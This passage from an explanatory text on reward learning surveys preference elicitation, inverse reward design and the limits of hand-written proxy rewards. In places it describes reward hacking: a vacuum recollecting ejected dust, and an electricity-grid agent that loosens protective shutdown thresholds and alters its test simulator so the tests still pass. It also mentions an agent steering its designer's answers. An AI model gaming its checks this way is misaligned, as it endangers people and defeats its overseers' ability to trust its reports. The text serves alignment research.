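|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Tighter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover women of different ages. These interviews are very short for a problem with so many outcomes. The program usually overestimated its own loss, so it tended to ask too many questions. The questions were also fairly easy. The first was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, although the third was only 0.13 away.

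The largest losses are less reassuring. With the looser threshold, one woman would have lost 0.28 on a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and best outcomes. The stopping rule limits the expected loss averaged over everyone the program considers possible, so it can fail badly for a woman with unusual preferences. The answers also came from stored utility functions, so they had none of the mistakes a tired or confused patient might make. The program treats every reply as correct and could not recover from such a mistake. However, long interviews also cause mistakes, so Chajewska and colleagues suggest that a short one might lead to better decisions.

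### Questions that reduce regret

An agent that has only bounds on the rewards cannot average over the possible answers to a question, so it cannot calculate an expected gain. Regan and Boutilier use the largest regret instead. They ask bound queries until the minimax regret is acceptably small. They choose each question using two policies: the current minimax-regret policy and the rival that the imaginary adversary would use against it. For each policy, they multiply the gap between a reward's upper and lower bounds by the discounted number of times the policy collects that reward. The larger product is the reward's score. They then ask whether the reward with the highest score is above the midpoint of its range. They do not ask about a reward that neither policy collects, however uncertain it is.

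In the running example, the project's value lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so the program would ask whether it is worth at least 0.55, the midpoint. If so, the project is certainly better than the repair and the regret is zero. If not, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.55, and the minimax regret falls from 0.17 to 0.04. Halving the range is simple, but the midpoint may not be where the decision changes. Here the two jobs tie at 0.5, so a question at 0.5 would have settled the choice either way.

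The rule still worked well in Regan and Boutilier's tests. In 20 random MDPs with 50 rewards each, it reduced minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. At the end, 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total length of the ranges. Always asking about the widest range, a simpler rule, cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Under the better rule, there were no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones.

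It usually had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. The remaining questions served to prove that the policy was good, which is a waste of time unless the user wants a guarantee.

In the computing-resource problem, which has 900 rewards, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 106 different rewards, or 12% of the total. When a version planned with maximin and chose its questions accordingly, they covered 68% of the rewards. The answers in this problem come from the servers, and each requires a long simulation, so a question can take a long time to answer even when no person has to think about it.

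Leaving most rewards unknown saves effort only as long as the decision problem stays the same. If someone adds an action or the transition probabilities change, a reward that never mattered may become important, and the agent will have to ask again.

### Planning several questions ahead

Both methods choose one question at a time, as if the agent had to decide immediately after the answer. This can make a question look useless when it would be valuable in combination with others. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each. All six neighbouring pairs are equally likely to be the one she likes. The agent can choose any neighbouring pair and get one of its two outcomes at random, or take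 a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

Without asking, the agent expects 0.35 from any pair, so it takes the safe outcome, which is worth 0.75. Suppose it asks whether she likes outcome 1. If she does, two pairs remain possible and the better choice is worth 0.725, still less than the safe outcome. If she doesn't, four pairs remain and the best choice is worth 0.50. The agent takes the safe outcome after either answer, so asking about outcome 1, or any other outcome in the ring, has no value on its own.

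But two or three well-chosen questions will always identify the pair she likes and raise the expected value to 0.95. If each question subtracts 0.02, as in Boutilier's work, the questions would subtract at most 0.06 and add 0.20, assuming her answers are correct. An agent that looks only one question ahead never asks the first one. The stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues would at least reveal the problem, since the expected loss remains 0.20. But every question would have a value of zero, so their program would have no basis for choosing one.

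Boutilier's solution is to treat the interview itself as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the state and keeps a probability distribution over what it might be. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The agent's actions are all the questions it could ask, each with a cost, and all the final decisions, each of which ends the interview. The value of asking question q is

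−cost(q) + γ Σ P(answer) V(distribution after the answer),

where V is the value of continuing in the best way, either with another question or with a decision. Questions that pay off only together therefore get the value they deserve. The model also allows for wrong answers, which Boutilier set at 3% in his experiments.

V is hard to compute because there are infinitely many utility functions and infinitely many distributions over them, so Boutilier approximates it with a simple quadratic function. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of the calculation took more than three hours on a computer of the time. Afterwards the program could choose each question within a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was so rough that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and Boutilier calls the results preliminary.

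A compromise is to look two or three questions ahead. This would have been enough for the ring, but the computation grows quickly. With ten possible yes-or-no questions, looking one ahead means considering 20 combinations of question and answer, and looking three ahead means considering 8,000. One-step methods remain common because they need little computation and the case where they fail is rather special, since no answer to any one question can change the decision.

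### Asking while the plan is being worked out

When the agent has to choose a long sequence of actions, even listing the policies that could be best may take too long. The agent can instead start planning with incomplete information and ask a question only when the planning calculation needs the answer. Weng and Zanuttini proposed such a method for MDPs in 2013, called interactive value iteration. Value iteration repeatedly improves its estimate of each state's long-term value by comparing the available actions. In the interactive version, the agent asks a person when the known constraints on the rewards do not determine which action is better, and keeps her answer as a new constraint.

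*Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, by Benabbou and Perny, applies the idea to decision trees, in which choices alternate with chance events. Their program starts at the last decisions and works back to the first. At each decision, it discards any plan that could not be best under any utility function that fits the answers so far. If the minimax regret among the remaining plans is too large, it asks about the outcome with the widest range of possible utilities, using a lottery set at the midpoint of that range. Once the regret is small enough, it keeps one plan and moves back to the previous decision.

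Small regrets can add up along a path, so if the user will accept a total regret of δ and no path contains more than η decisions, the program allows a regret of at most δ/η at each decision. For example, if the user will accept a total regret of 0.05 and no path has more than five decisions, the program would keep asking questions until the regret at each decision was at most 0.01.

Benabbou and Perny compared this with a two-stage method that finds every plan that could be best before asking any questions. They tested both methods with simulated users and a tolerance of 0.05.

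| Depth of the tree | Asking during planning | Asking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 seconds, 17.0 questions | 1.7 seconds, 8.9 questions |
| 10 | 0.4 seconds, 21.0 questions | 14.5 seconds, 10.9 questions |
| 12 | 1.2 seconds, 22.3 questions | 35 minutes, 12.2 questions |

For trees of depth 14 or more, the two-stage method was still running after five hours, while the interleaved method solved trees of depth 18 in just over a minute with fewer than 30 questions. But on the smaller trees, the interleaved method needed almost twice as many questions, probably because it has to settle late decisions before it has determined whether the final plan will reach them. Planning first and asking afterwards is therefore better when the tree is small enough and a person's time is scarcer than the computer's.

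### Learning the reward or improving the decision

Many programs choose the question whose answer should reduce their uncertainty most, whether or not that answer would affect a decision. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. The expected reduction in entropy is called the information gain. It is often easier to compute than the value of information, but it can lead a program to ask the wrong question.

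Suppose the agent could also spend the day answering letters, which is worth 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability. A perfect answer about the letters gives 1 bit of information, compared with 0.97 bits for a perfect answer about the project, so an agent that maximises information gain will ask about the letters. But that answer is worth nothing to the agent, because it would never choose the letters over a repair worth 0.5. A perfect answer about the project is worth 0.16.

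*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between learning the reward and learning a good policy from demonstrations. The agent chooses a starting state, and an expert shows what she would do from there. A scientist who wants to know what motivates mice in a maze cares about the reward itself, so the agent should maximise information gain about the reward. Someone who wants a reliable driving program cares about its policy. Once it is clear that braking is better than accelerating in a given state, that person doesn't need to know how much better.

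The second aim is a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent tracks whether each alternative to its current action in each state would be no better, slightly better or much better, and asks for the demonstration that should reveal most about these labels. It still maximises information gain, but about its own possible mistakes instead of the reward. An alternative counts as much better if it would add at least ε(1 − γ) to the long-term value. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this threshold is 0.01, and losses below it at every step add up to less than 0.1 over an endless future, after discounting.

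An agent that measures the wrong uncertainty can fail to learn at all. Bajgar and colleagues examine an earlier method in which the agent asks for demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In their test world, one corner is a "jail" that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert chooses among them at random, and no number of demonstrations will make her predictable. An agent using the earlier method can therefore keep asking about the jail forever.

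*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two criteria in assistants based on language models. The paper's program, REVOIR, makes a weighted list of what the user might mean by an ambiguous request. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's replies, estimates how good its next action would be after each reply, and subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer the question. It asks only if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting at once.

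On a set of ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked more questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, this version and a related method that asks until its uncertainty is low enough asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, while a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also satisfied about six percentage points more of the preferences than a program that always asked. Language models that only reasoned before replying asked very few questions, and more reasoning made them ask even fewer.

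REVOIR also accounts for the user's ability to correct mistakes. If she can easily reject an unsuitable answer and say why, acting at once also provides information, and asking first may add nothing. In a test with a small model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. The same reasoning favours asking first when a mistake would be serious or irreversible.

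These results come from users simulated by language models. Human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic score for quality in 41 of 57, so the simulation is reasonable but far from exact. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so it would presumably take the safe outcome in Boutilier's ring.

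### When information gain does worse than random questions

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, study assistive robots, such as powered exoskeletons, for which each question is slow because the user has to try a new setting and say whether she prefers it to the previous one. Nobody knows beforehand how a setting will affect her body, for instance how much energy she will use, so the program has to learn both the effects of each setting and how much she values them. This means the robot may not know how to produce the most informative comparison.

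Their method concentrates on settings for which the program cannot yet predict whether she would prefer them to the current one. It chooses the trial that should most reduce this uncertainty across the whole group of such settings, and counts what the trial will show about the robot's effects as well as about her preferences. Park and Collins compared this "boundary" method with random trials and with ordinary information gain on 30 simulated users, whose preferences depended on eight measured outcomes. To predict preferences between new pairs of outcomes with an error of 10%, the three methods needed the following numbers of questions:

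| Method | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Random | 958 |
| Information gain | 563 |
| Boundary | 413 |

At two minutes per question, the boundary method would still take almost 14 hours, about 18 fewer than random trials. Many of the questions were used to predict preferences between outcomes that the user values almost equally. About 50 questions were enough to predict preferences between outcomes with a clearer difference in value.

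The advantage of choosing questions by information gain shrank as the number of measured outcomes grew. With the largest number tested, this method needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it favors remote combinations of outcomes about which the program has almost no data. The possible reward functions differ strongly there, so a question seems informative, but the answer gives little information about the comparisons that matter. Random choice spreads the questions more evenly.

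However, these counts measure how well each method learns the reward, not how well it chooses. After 1,000 questions, Park and Collins had the program select the best setting from the full range, and the boundary method did about as well as information gain. The boundary method did better when they restricted the available settings in 210 ways, as new hardware or safety rules might, and had the program choose again without further questions. Learning more than the present decision requires can therefore be worthwhile if the agent will face other decisions later. A value-of-information calculation can include this benefit, but only if someone lists those later decisions and says how likely they are.

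### When the agent is wrongly confident

All the probabilistic methods calculate the value of a question from the agent's current beliefs, so an agent that is confident and wrong will not ask. If it gave the project only a 5% chance of being good, it would value a perfect answer at 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. With a penalty of 0.03 for asking, it would do the repair without asking, even if a more sensible probability was 40%, which would make the answer worth 0.16.

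Earlier teaching can easily make a learning program falsely confident. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. She keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. An ordinary learning program may infer that she doesn't mind the robot carrying it close to people, and will then have to use its first questions to correct this mistake.

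Merker and colleagues start from an existing method that detects which features the demonstrations taught well and which they neglected, and uses a language model to identify irrelevant ones. They then use these results to change the prior. The robot keeps what it learnt about the laptop, starts again with no assumption about how much the distance to people matters, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected feature, so maximising information gain leads it to ask about that feature. In simulation, the new prior improved the results by up to 30.8% over the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions.

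The robot also explains what it is unsure about and asks the user to focus on that when she compares two movements. In a user study, the new prior and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learnt, and they worked better together. The calculation assumes that a user who hears the explanation ignores every other feature. If the robot asks her to focus on distance from people, but she rejects a movement because it brings the mug near the laptop, the robot will attribute her choice to the distance from people and draw the wrong conclusion about her preferences.

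## Treating a hand-written reward as evidence about the intended one

Many designers write a reward function, train an agent with it, watch what it does and edit the numbers until the behaviour looks right. The result is a proxy reward, which may differ from the true reward, the one they intend. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe this ad hoc trial and error among experts in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The process shows only that the proxy works in the situations where the designer tried it.

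An agent that maximises a hand-written reward can do things that nobody wanted. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust may eject the dust and collect it again. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a faulty specification of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat the hand-written reward as evidence about the intended one.

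### Working back from the proxy

In ordinary reward design, the designer knows what she wants and looks for a reward function that makes the agent do it. *RDA* (2026) describes an automated version, in which a program looks for the reward whose trained policy best matches an instruction given as text or video. In inverse reward design, the agent instead knows the hand-written reward, called the proxy, and the training environment, and has to infer the true reward.

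The inference assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write each reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of grass that a robot crosses. If w is a candidate for the true weights, the probability of the proxy is

P(proxy | w) = exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

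φ lists the feature totals that the agent would collect in the training environment by following the proxy, so w·φ is the true value of that behaviour if w is right. The parameter β describes how reliably the designer finds a good proxy, like b in the Bradley-Terry model. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each w.

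Suppose that in training a robot can reach its target over four squares of dirt or two squares of grass. The designer sets the reward per square at −1 for dirt and −3 for grass. The training environment has no lava, so she leaves its reward blank and the program treats it as 0. The robot takes the dirt route. Suppose also that half of the proxy rewards she could have written lead to the dirt route and half to the grass route, that β = 1, and that three candidates for the true reward are equally likely beforehand.

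| Candidate | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance of a proxy leading to dirt | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava harmless | −1 | −3 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Lava harmful | −1 | −3 | −10 | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Grass no worse than dirt | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The dirt route is worth −4 under all three candidates, so exp(β w·φ) is the same for each. Dividing by Z(w) distinguishes them, because it compares the −4 with what other proxies would have achieved. If grass were no worse than dirt, a fairly competent designer would probably have written a proxy that led to the grass route, so the third candidate loses most of its probability. Adding a constant to the value of every route would not change these probabilities, because it would multiply the exponential and Z(w) by the same factor.

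The first two candidates stay equally likely because they assign the same rewards to everything in the training environment. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the value the designer left blank.

Z(w) is hard to compute in larger problems because it requires working out the agent's behaviour for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other sums over possible trajectories instead of proxies, which amounts to running inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour that her proxy produces in training. β is larger when the designer is assumed to be more reliable.

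### Crossing lava

Suppose the robot must choose between a detour over eight squares of dirt and a shortcut over two squares of dirt and one of lava. The shortcut is worth −2 under the proxy and the detour −8, so a robot that takes the proxy literally drives through the lava. The probabilities in the table give lava a mean reward of about −4.7, so the shortcut is worth about −6.7 on average. This is still more than the detour's −8, so a robot that plans with the mean reward also drives through the lava, even though it knows that lava may be harmful.

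Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot samples reward functions from its distribution and picks the route with the highest worst-case value across the sample. Here the shortcut could be worth −12 and the detour is always worth −8, so the robot takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled functions.

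"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training maps had 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. In one version, the designer had not thought of lava. In another, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The hand-written reward might rely on either sensor, so a cautious robot using inverse reward design headed for squares that both identified as the target. In both versions, inverse reward design largely kept the robot out of the lava, while a robot that simply maximized the hand-written reward often entered it.

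These tests gave the robot a convenient feature for each terrain. Two harder versions replaced the features with 50 numbers per square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. In the first, the designers' proxy was a linear function of these numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, and the method worked about as well as before. It did much worse in the second, where a classifier labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the proxy assigned rewards to those labels. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the robot's inference used only the labels.

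To plan for the worst case, the robot can use the reward function that is worst for the whole route or the one that is worst at each step. Choosing at each step is more pessimistic, because the reward function can change along the way, but it worked better in Lavaland. A small sample may contain one function that penalises lava and another that penalises something else, but none that penalises both, and choosing at each step lets the robot account for both penalties.

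Like maximin, this kind of planning depends on where zero is set. If the designer gives one action a zero on every feature, the robot will choose that action unless another is better under every sampled reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare several reference points. Setting the starting position to zero under every reward function makes the robot inclined to stay put when it is unsure. Setting the average behaviour in training to zero makes it try to repeat what it did there. That worked best in Lavaland, probably because the robot could usually still find a familiar kind of route. The researchers chose their planning method after a preliminary comparison on similar problems, so the main results may slightly overstate how well it works.

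Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. If a designer had written a reward for repairs without considering new projects, a cautious agent would keep doing repairs. Inverse reward design can show that the proxy gives no evidence about a new project's worth, but someone still has to find out what the project is worth. The researchers suggest using the distribution to decide what to ask the designer next.

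### Writing one reward for each environment

Designers often find that fixing the behaviour in one environment spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment. In a room with a vase but no people, for instance, the designer only has to balance the risk to the vase against the length of the robot's path. The program treats each proxy as independent evidence about a single true reward, so it multiplies their probabilities.

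In Ratner and colleagues' main studies, 30 people adjusted sliders to set rewards in a grid world, and 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep away from a person and a vase. On average, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. People also found it easier. Part of the improvement might have come from the inference, so Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single reward. This reduced its regret, but separate rewards still did better.

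The advantage of writing separate rewards depends on how the task divides. It was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five, the designer still had to consider every feature at once, and with only two, the problem was easy with either method. Writing separate rewards saved people time when there were five environments, but the difference was not significant with three, seven or nine.

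Environments where few reward functions produced the right behaviour were harder for designers but led to lower regret later. In such an environment, a proxy that works is likely to be close to the true reward. An easy training environment can therefore leave the agent with little information about that reward.

Participants in these studies saw the desired path and only had to find reward values that produced it. The results show that the method helps people translate known behaviour into rewards, but not that it helps someone who has not decided what the robot should do or who cannot recognise a good result.

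### Asking the designer to choose among proxies

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what a finished proxy reward leaves out. Alice is writing a reward for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, she adjusts the weights for price and stops until the program picks the best flight available, a $7 nonstop. She forgets about overnight flights because the program never wrongly chooses one. Her proxy shows that the $7 flight is best, but not how she would choose between a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one.

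Their program therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, neither of which would pick the best flight. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so if the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding the overnight flight must be worth more than $2 to her. Her choices from small sets of options show how she ranks inferior behaviour, which she would never reveal by writing the best proxy she can. With four proxies, a perfect designer who picks the best gives one of four possible answers, but enough pairwise choices can distinguish all 24 possible rankings.

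A small set also makes Z(w) easy to compute, since it covers only the proxies in the set. Mindermann and colleagues choose each set to maximise information gain about the true reward. In another kind of question, the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest, perhaps with a slider.

The tests used 20 questions in a flight-shopping problem with 20 features and in a grid world with 20 objects. Ordinary inverse reward design did better at first, because choosing from all the proxies gives more information than choosing from a few. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets of proxies led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and carefully chosen sets did better still. But the users were simulated, and their mistakes followed the same formula, with the same β, that the program assumed.

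The method also does not solve the lava problem. If a feature is absent from the training environment, its weight does not affect what the agent does there, so no choice among proxies can reveal it. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that the program could design new training environments as well as new questions.

### When two sources disagree

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes someone who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A program that infers her reward from what she says will reach a different answer from one that infers it from what she does, and at least one of them will be confidently wrong. She may say "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

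Multiplying the probabilities, as Ratner and colleagues do, can give a bad answer when sources conflict. Suppose each of two sources reports the true weight on cake with a Gaussian error that has a standard deviation of 1. If one reports 0 and the other 10, and there is no other information, Bayes' rule gives a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The agent is then confident in a value that both reports make very unlikely, and exactly as confident as if both had reported 5. The calculation assumes the error model is right, although such a large disagreement is good evidence that it is wrong.

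Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to become less certain in such cases. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates a set of behaviours, some from an agent that follows one reward and the rest from an agent that follows the other. It then looks for a single reward function that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with different proportions of the two agents' behaviours gives a distribution over rewards. They prove that, under their model of noisy planning, following any reward in this distribution achieves at least as much true value as following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is modest because both original rewards may be bad.

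A second version, MIRD-IF, allows that each source may be right about some features and wrong about others. It combines weights from both before simulating the behaviour, so its distribution covers more possibilities.

MIRD and MIRD-IF lead to different behaviour in a cooking example. An agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. Both reward sources give pasta 1, but one gives cake 3 and toast 0, while the other gives cake 0 and toast 3. The agent tries to avoid steps that would prevent it from satisfying a reward it still considers possible. Under MIRD it makes dough, because neither source would have led it to make pasta. Under MIRD-IF it leaves the flour alone, because the value each source gives its highest-scoring dish might be wrong, in which case pasta would be best.

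Both choices are sensible under different assumptions about the errors. Treating the sources' agreement as informative lets the agent do useful work, but if the sources share a mistake, the agent will act on it. Allowing for more kinds of error makes the true reward less likely to be missing, but the agent may do nothing useful. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD for an agent that has to act and MIRD-IF when it is more important to keep the true reward in the distribution. The experiments used one small environment, so most of the support comes from the proofs.

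### Where the assumptions fail

These methods assume someone has listed the features that matter. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that rewards linear in given features are still a common simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent the true reward well. A new line of research presents the same difficulty, because its value may depend on something nobody has thought to measure.

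If the true reward is missing from the candidates, more evidence can make the agent confident in a wrong one. Mindermann and colleagues simulated users whose true reward included interactions between features. The program learnt the reward well when it allowed for interactions, even though its queries used only simple linear proxies. When it assumed a linear reward, it became very confident in its answer but made poor decisions in new environments.

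The assumption that the designer is nearly optimal is easier to defend than it sounds, because it concerns the agent's behaviour rather than the numbers in the reward. A designer may confuse immediate reward with long-term value, as people often do, but this does no harm if she has checked that the agent behaves well in training, since the inference uses only the behaviour her numbers produce. Problems arise when that behaviour is worse than she thinks. Booth and colleagues found that designing rewards by trial and error leads to overfitting and to rewards that specify the wrong task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' error model treats mistakes as random, so it does not cover a bias that affects every proxy reward she writes.

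Relying only on behaviour also discards information. Suppose the designer had thought of lava and written −10 for it, although there was none in training. That number would not have changed the robot's behaviour in training, so the robot would still consider lava equally likely to be harmless or harmful. A designer who gives deliberate instructions about unfamiliar situations needs a model that takes those instructions into account, such as a bound query or a prior.

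### How much information a fixed reward needs

Even a careful designer can supply only a limited amount of information. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. In their model, the true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, and the designer's proxy also depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

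Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The contemporary value is the best expected value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. A robot with a randomly initialised neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there. The value is called contemporary because it represents the world before anyone deploys the agent. The primordial value is the best expected value a capable agent can achieve by pursuing a reward function unrelated to the true one. Such an agent might rearrange the world into a state that scores well on its own reward function but is useless to people. Marklund and colleagues take the primordial value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

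The mutual information between the proxy and the true reward measures how much the proxy reveals. It is the information about the true reward, in bits, that we expect to gain by learning the proxy. If the designer conveys her wishes in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least this many bits, whether she writes code or labels data.

Let t be the safety threshold. Let e be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward obtained in that case. Let p be the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could produce it, averaged over the environments it might face. To avoid catastrophe, the information in the proxy must be at least

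(1/p) × [t log₂(t/e) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − e))].

The theorem has two main conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so that learning one outcome's reward gives no information about another's. Knowing which outcomes the agent can bring about must also give no information about which outcomes are good.

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group will be attainable. The designer must write the proxy before she knows which. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward, so the designer has to identify promising outcomes in every group. Raising the chance of a safe result from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or about 2,300 bits in total,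 although only the bits for the attainable group will affect the result.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If its proxy counts outages and the results of simulated tests, the agent may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then change the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could rule out this trick once she knew about it, but there are too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data and that a plan might need millions or billions of them.

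That estimate is much less certain than the theorem. The bracketed part of the formula grows slowly, rising only from 2.3 to 9 bits if e is one in a million instead of 1%. A billion groups would then need about 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. People could hardly supply that through pairwise comparisons, which give at most one bit each, but a large collection of text holds more. To reach a terabyte per outcome, safe outcomes would have to be extraordinarily rare. This is possible if "outcomes" include every string of sensor readings, most of which are noise, but an agent that generalises at all could easily dismiss the noise.

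Marklund and colleagues account for generalisation by grouping similar outcomes into cells and assuming that the true reward is constant within a cell and independent between cells. The same formula holds, with p as the chance of reaching some outcome in a cell. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the argument is weaker for broad cells. If one cell is "the grid runs much as it does today" and the agent can almost always reach it, p is close to 1 and the lower bound becomes small. The main difficulty for a designer is describing such a cell without leaving loopholes, and the theorem assumes the cells are already known.

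### Why a weaker agent can do better

In this model, random or simple behaviour is safe. Catastrophe requires an agent that is good at finding outcomes with a high proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues therefore examine an agent that must stay close to a starting distribution over policies, here the best uninformed policies. A parameter λ sets how strongly the agent pursues the proxy. In the solution, each policy's probability is its starting probability times exp(λ × expected proxy reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

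Suppose 50% of the starting policies score 0.4 on both true value and proxy value, and 49.9% score 0.6 on both. The remaining 0.1% exploit a loophole and score 1 on proxy value but −1 on true value.

| Pressure λ | Probability of exploiting the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 85% | −0.77 |

Moderate pressure favours the better ordinary policies, while strong pressure favours the loophole. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, Goldilocks' Law. If the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, then some proxy and some positive λ give a result above the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply. Developers already limit this pressure when they keep a language model close to its earlier version or stop training early. But the theorem provides no method for finding the right λ and no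 estimate of the gain, and a restricted agent may also miss valuable things that only a more capable one could do.

### Rewards that keep changing

The lower bound applies to a proxy that stays fixed after the agent learns about its environment. It still applies to inverse reward design, despite that method's uncertainty about the intended reward. An agent that infers a distribution over rewards from one proxy and plans with the mean is pursuing a single fixed reward, and the inference adds no new information from the designer. Planning for the worst of a fixed set of sampled rewards also gives each trajectory a fixed score. This worst-case planning kept the robot safe in Lavaland because a familiar route was usually available, which the theorem's conditions do not guarantee.

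Marklund and colleagues note that an agent that keeps learning can get more evidence of what the designer wants from her comments on what it does, from asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and possibly from the environment itself. In the example with 1,000 groups, if she could wait until she knew which group was attainable, the lower bound would fall from about 2,300 bits to 2.3, because she would no longer need to plan for the other 999. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such learning is enough to prevent catastrophe.

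*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one way to update a hand-written proxy. A person compares the behaviour the proxy produces with that of a reference policy, and the program changes the proxy only where the proxy wrongly gave a high reward. According to the paper, a few targeted changes may restore nearly optimal behaviour. That fits Marklund and colleagues' observation that designers can usually fix a known fault, but the method works only if the faulty behaviour first appears somewhere harmless.

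Updating therefore helps most if the agent asks before doing anything irreversible and the designer can judge the outcomes it proposes. The agent must also have no reason to steer the designer's answers, a danger that already arose with Dewey's value learner. The theorem does not cover rewards for actions rather than outcomes, such as a reward for imitating people. It also does not settle whether a trained system with frozen parameters behaves as if it were maximising a fixed reward, a question Marklund and colleagues leave for future research.

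## Putting many dissimilar activities on one scale

A designer who has found a sensible reward for each activity still has to combine the rewards. For example, an assistant might divide its days between answering letters, mending equipment and doing research. An office manager gives a good day's letters 40 points out of 50, a mechanic gives a good day's repairs 8 out of 10, and a scientist gives a good day's research 0.9 out of 1. Each scale may work well for ranking results within its own activity. But if the designer copies the three numbers into one reward function, the assistant will answer letters every day, because 40 is more than 8 or 0.9.

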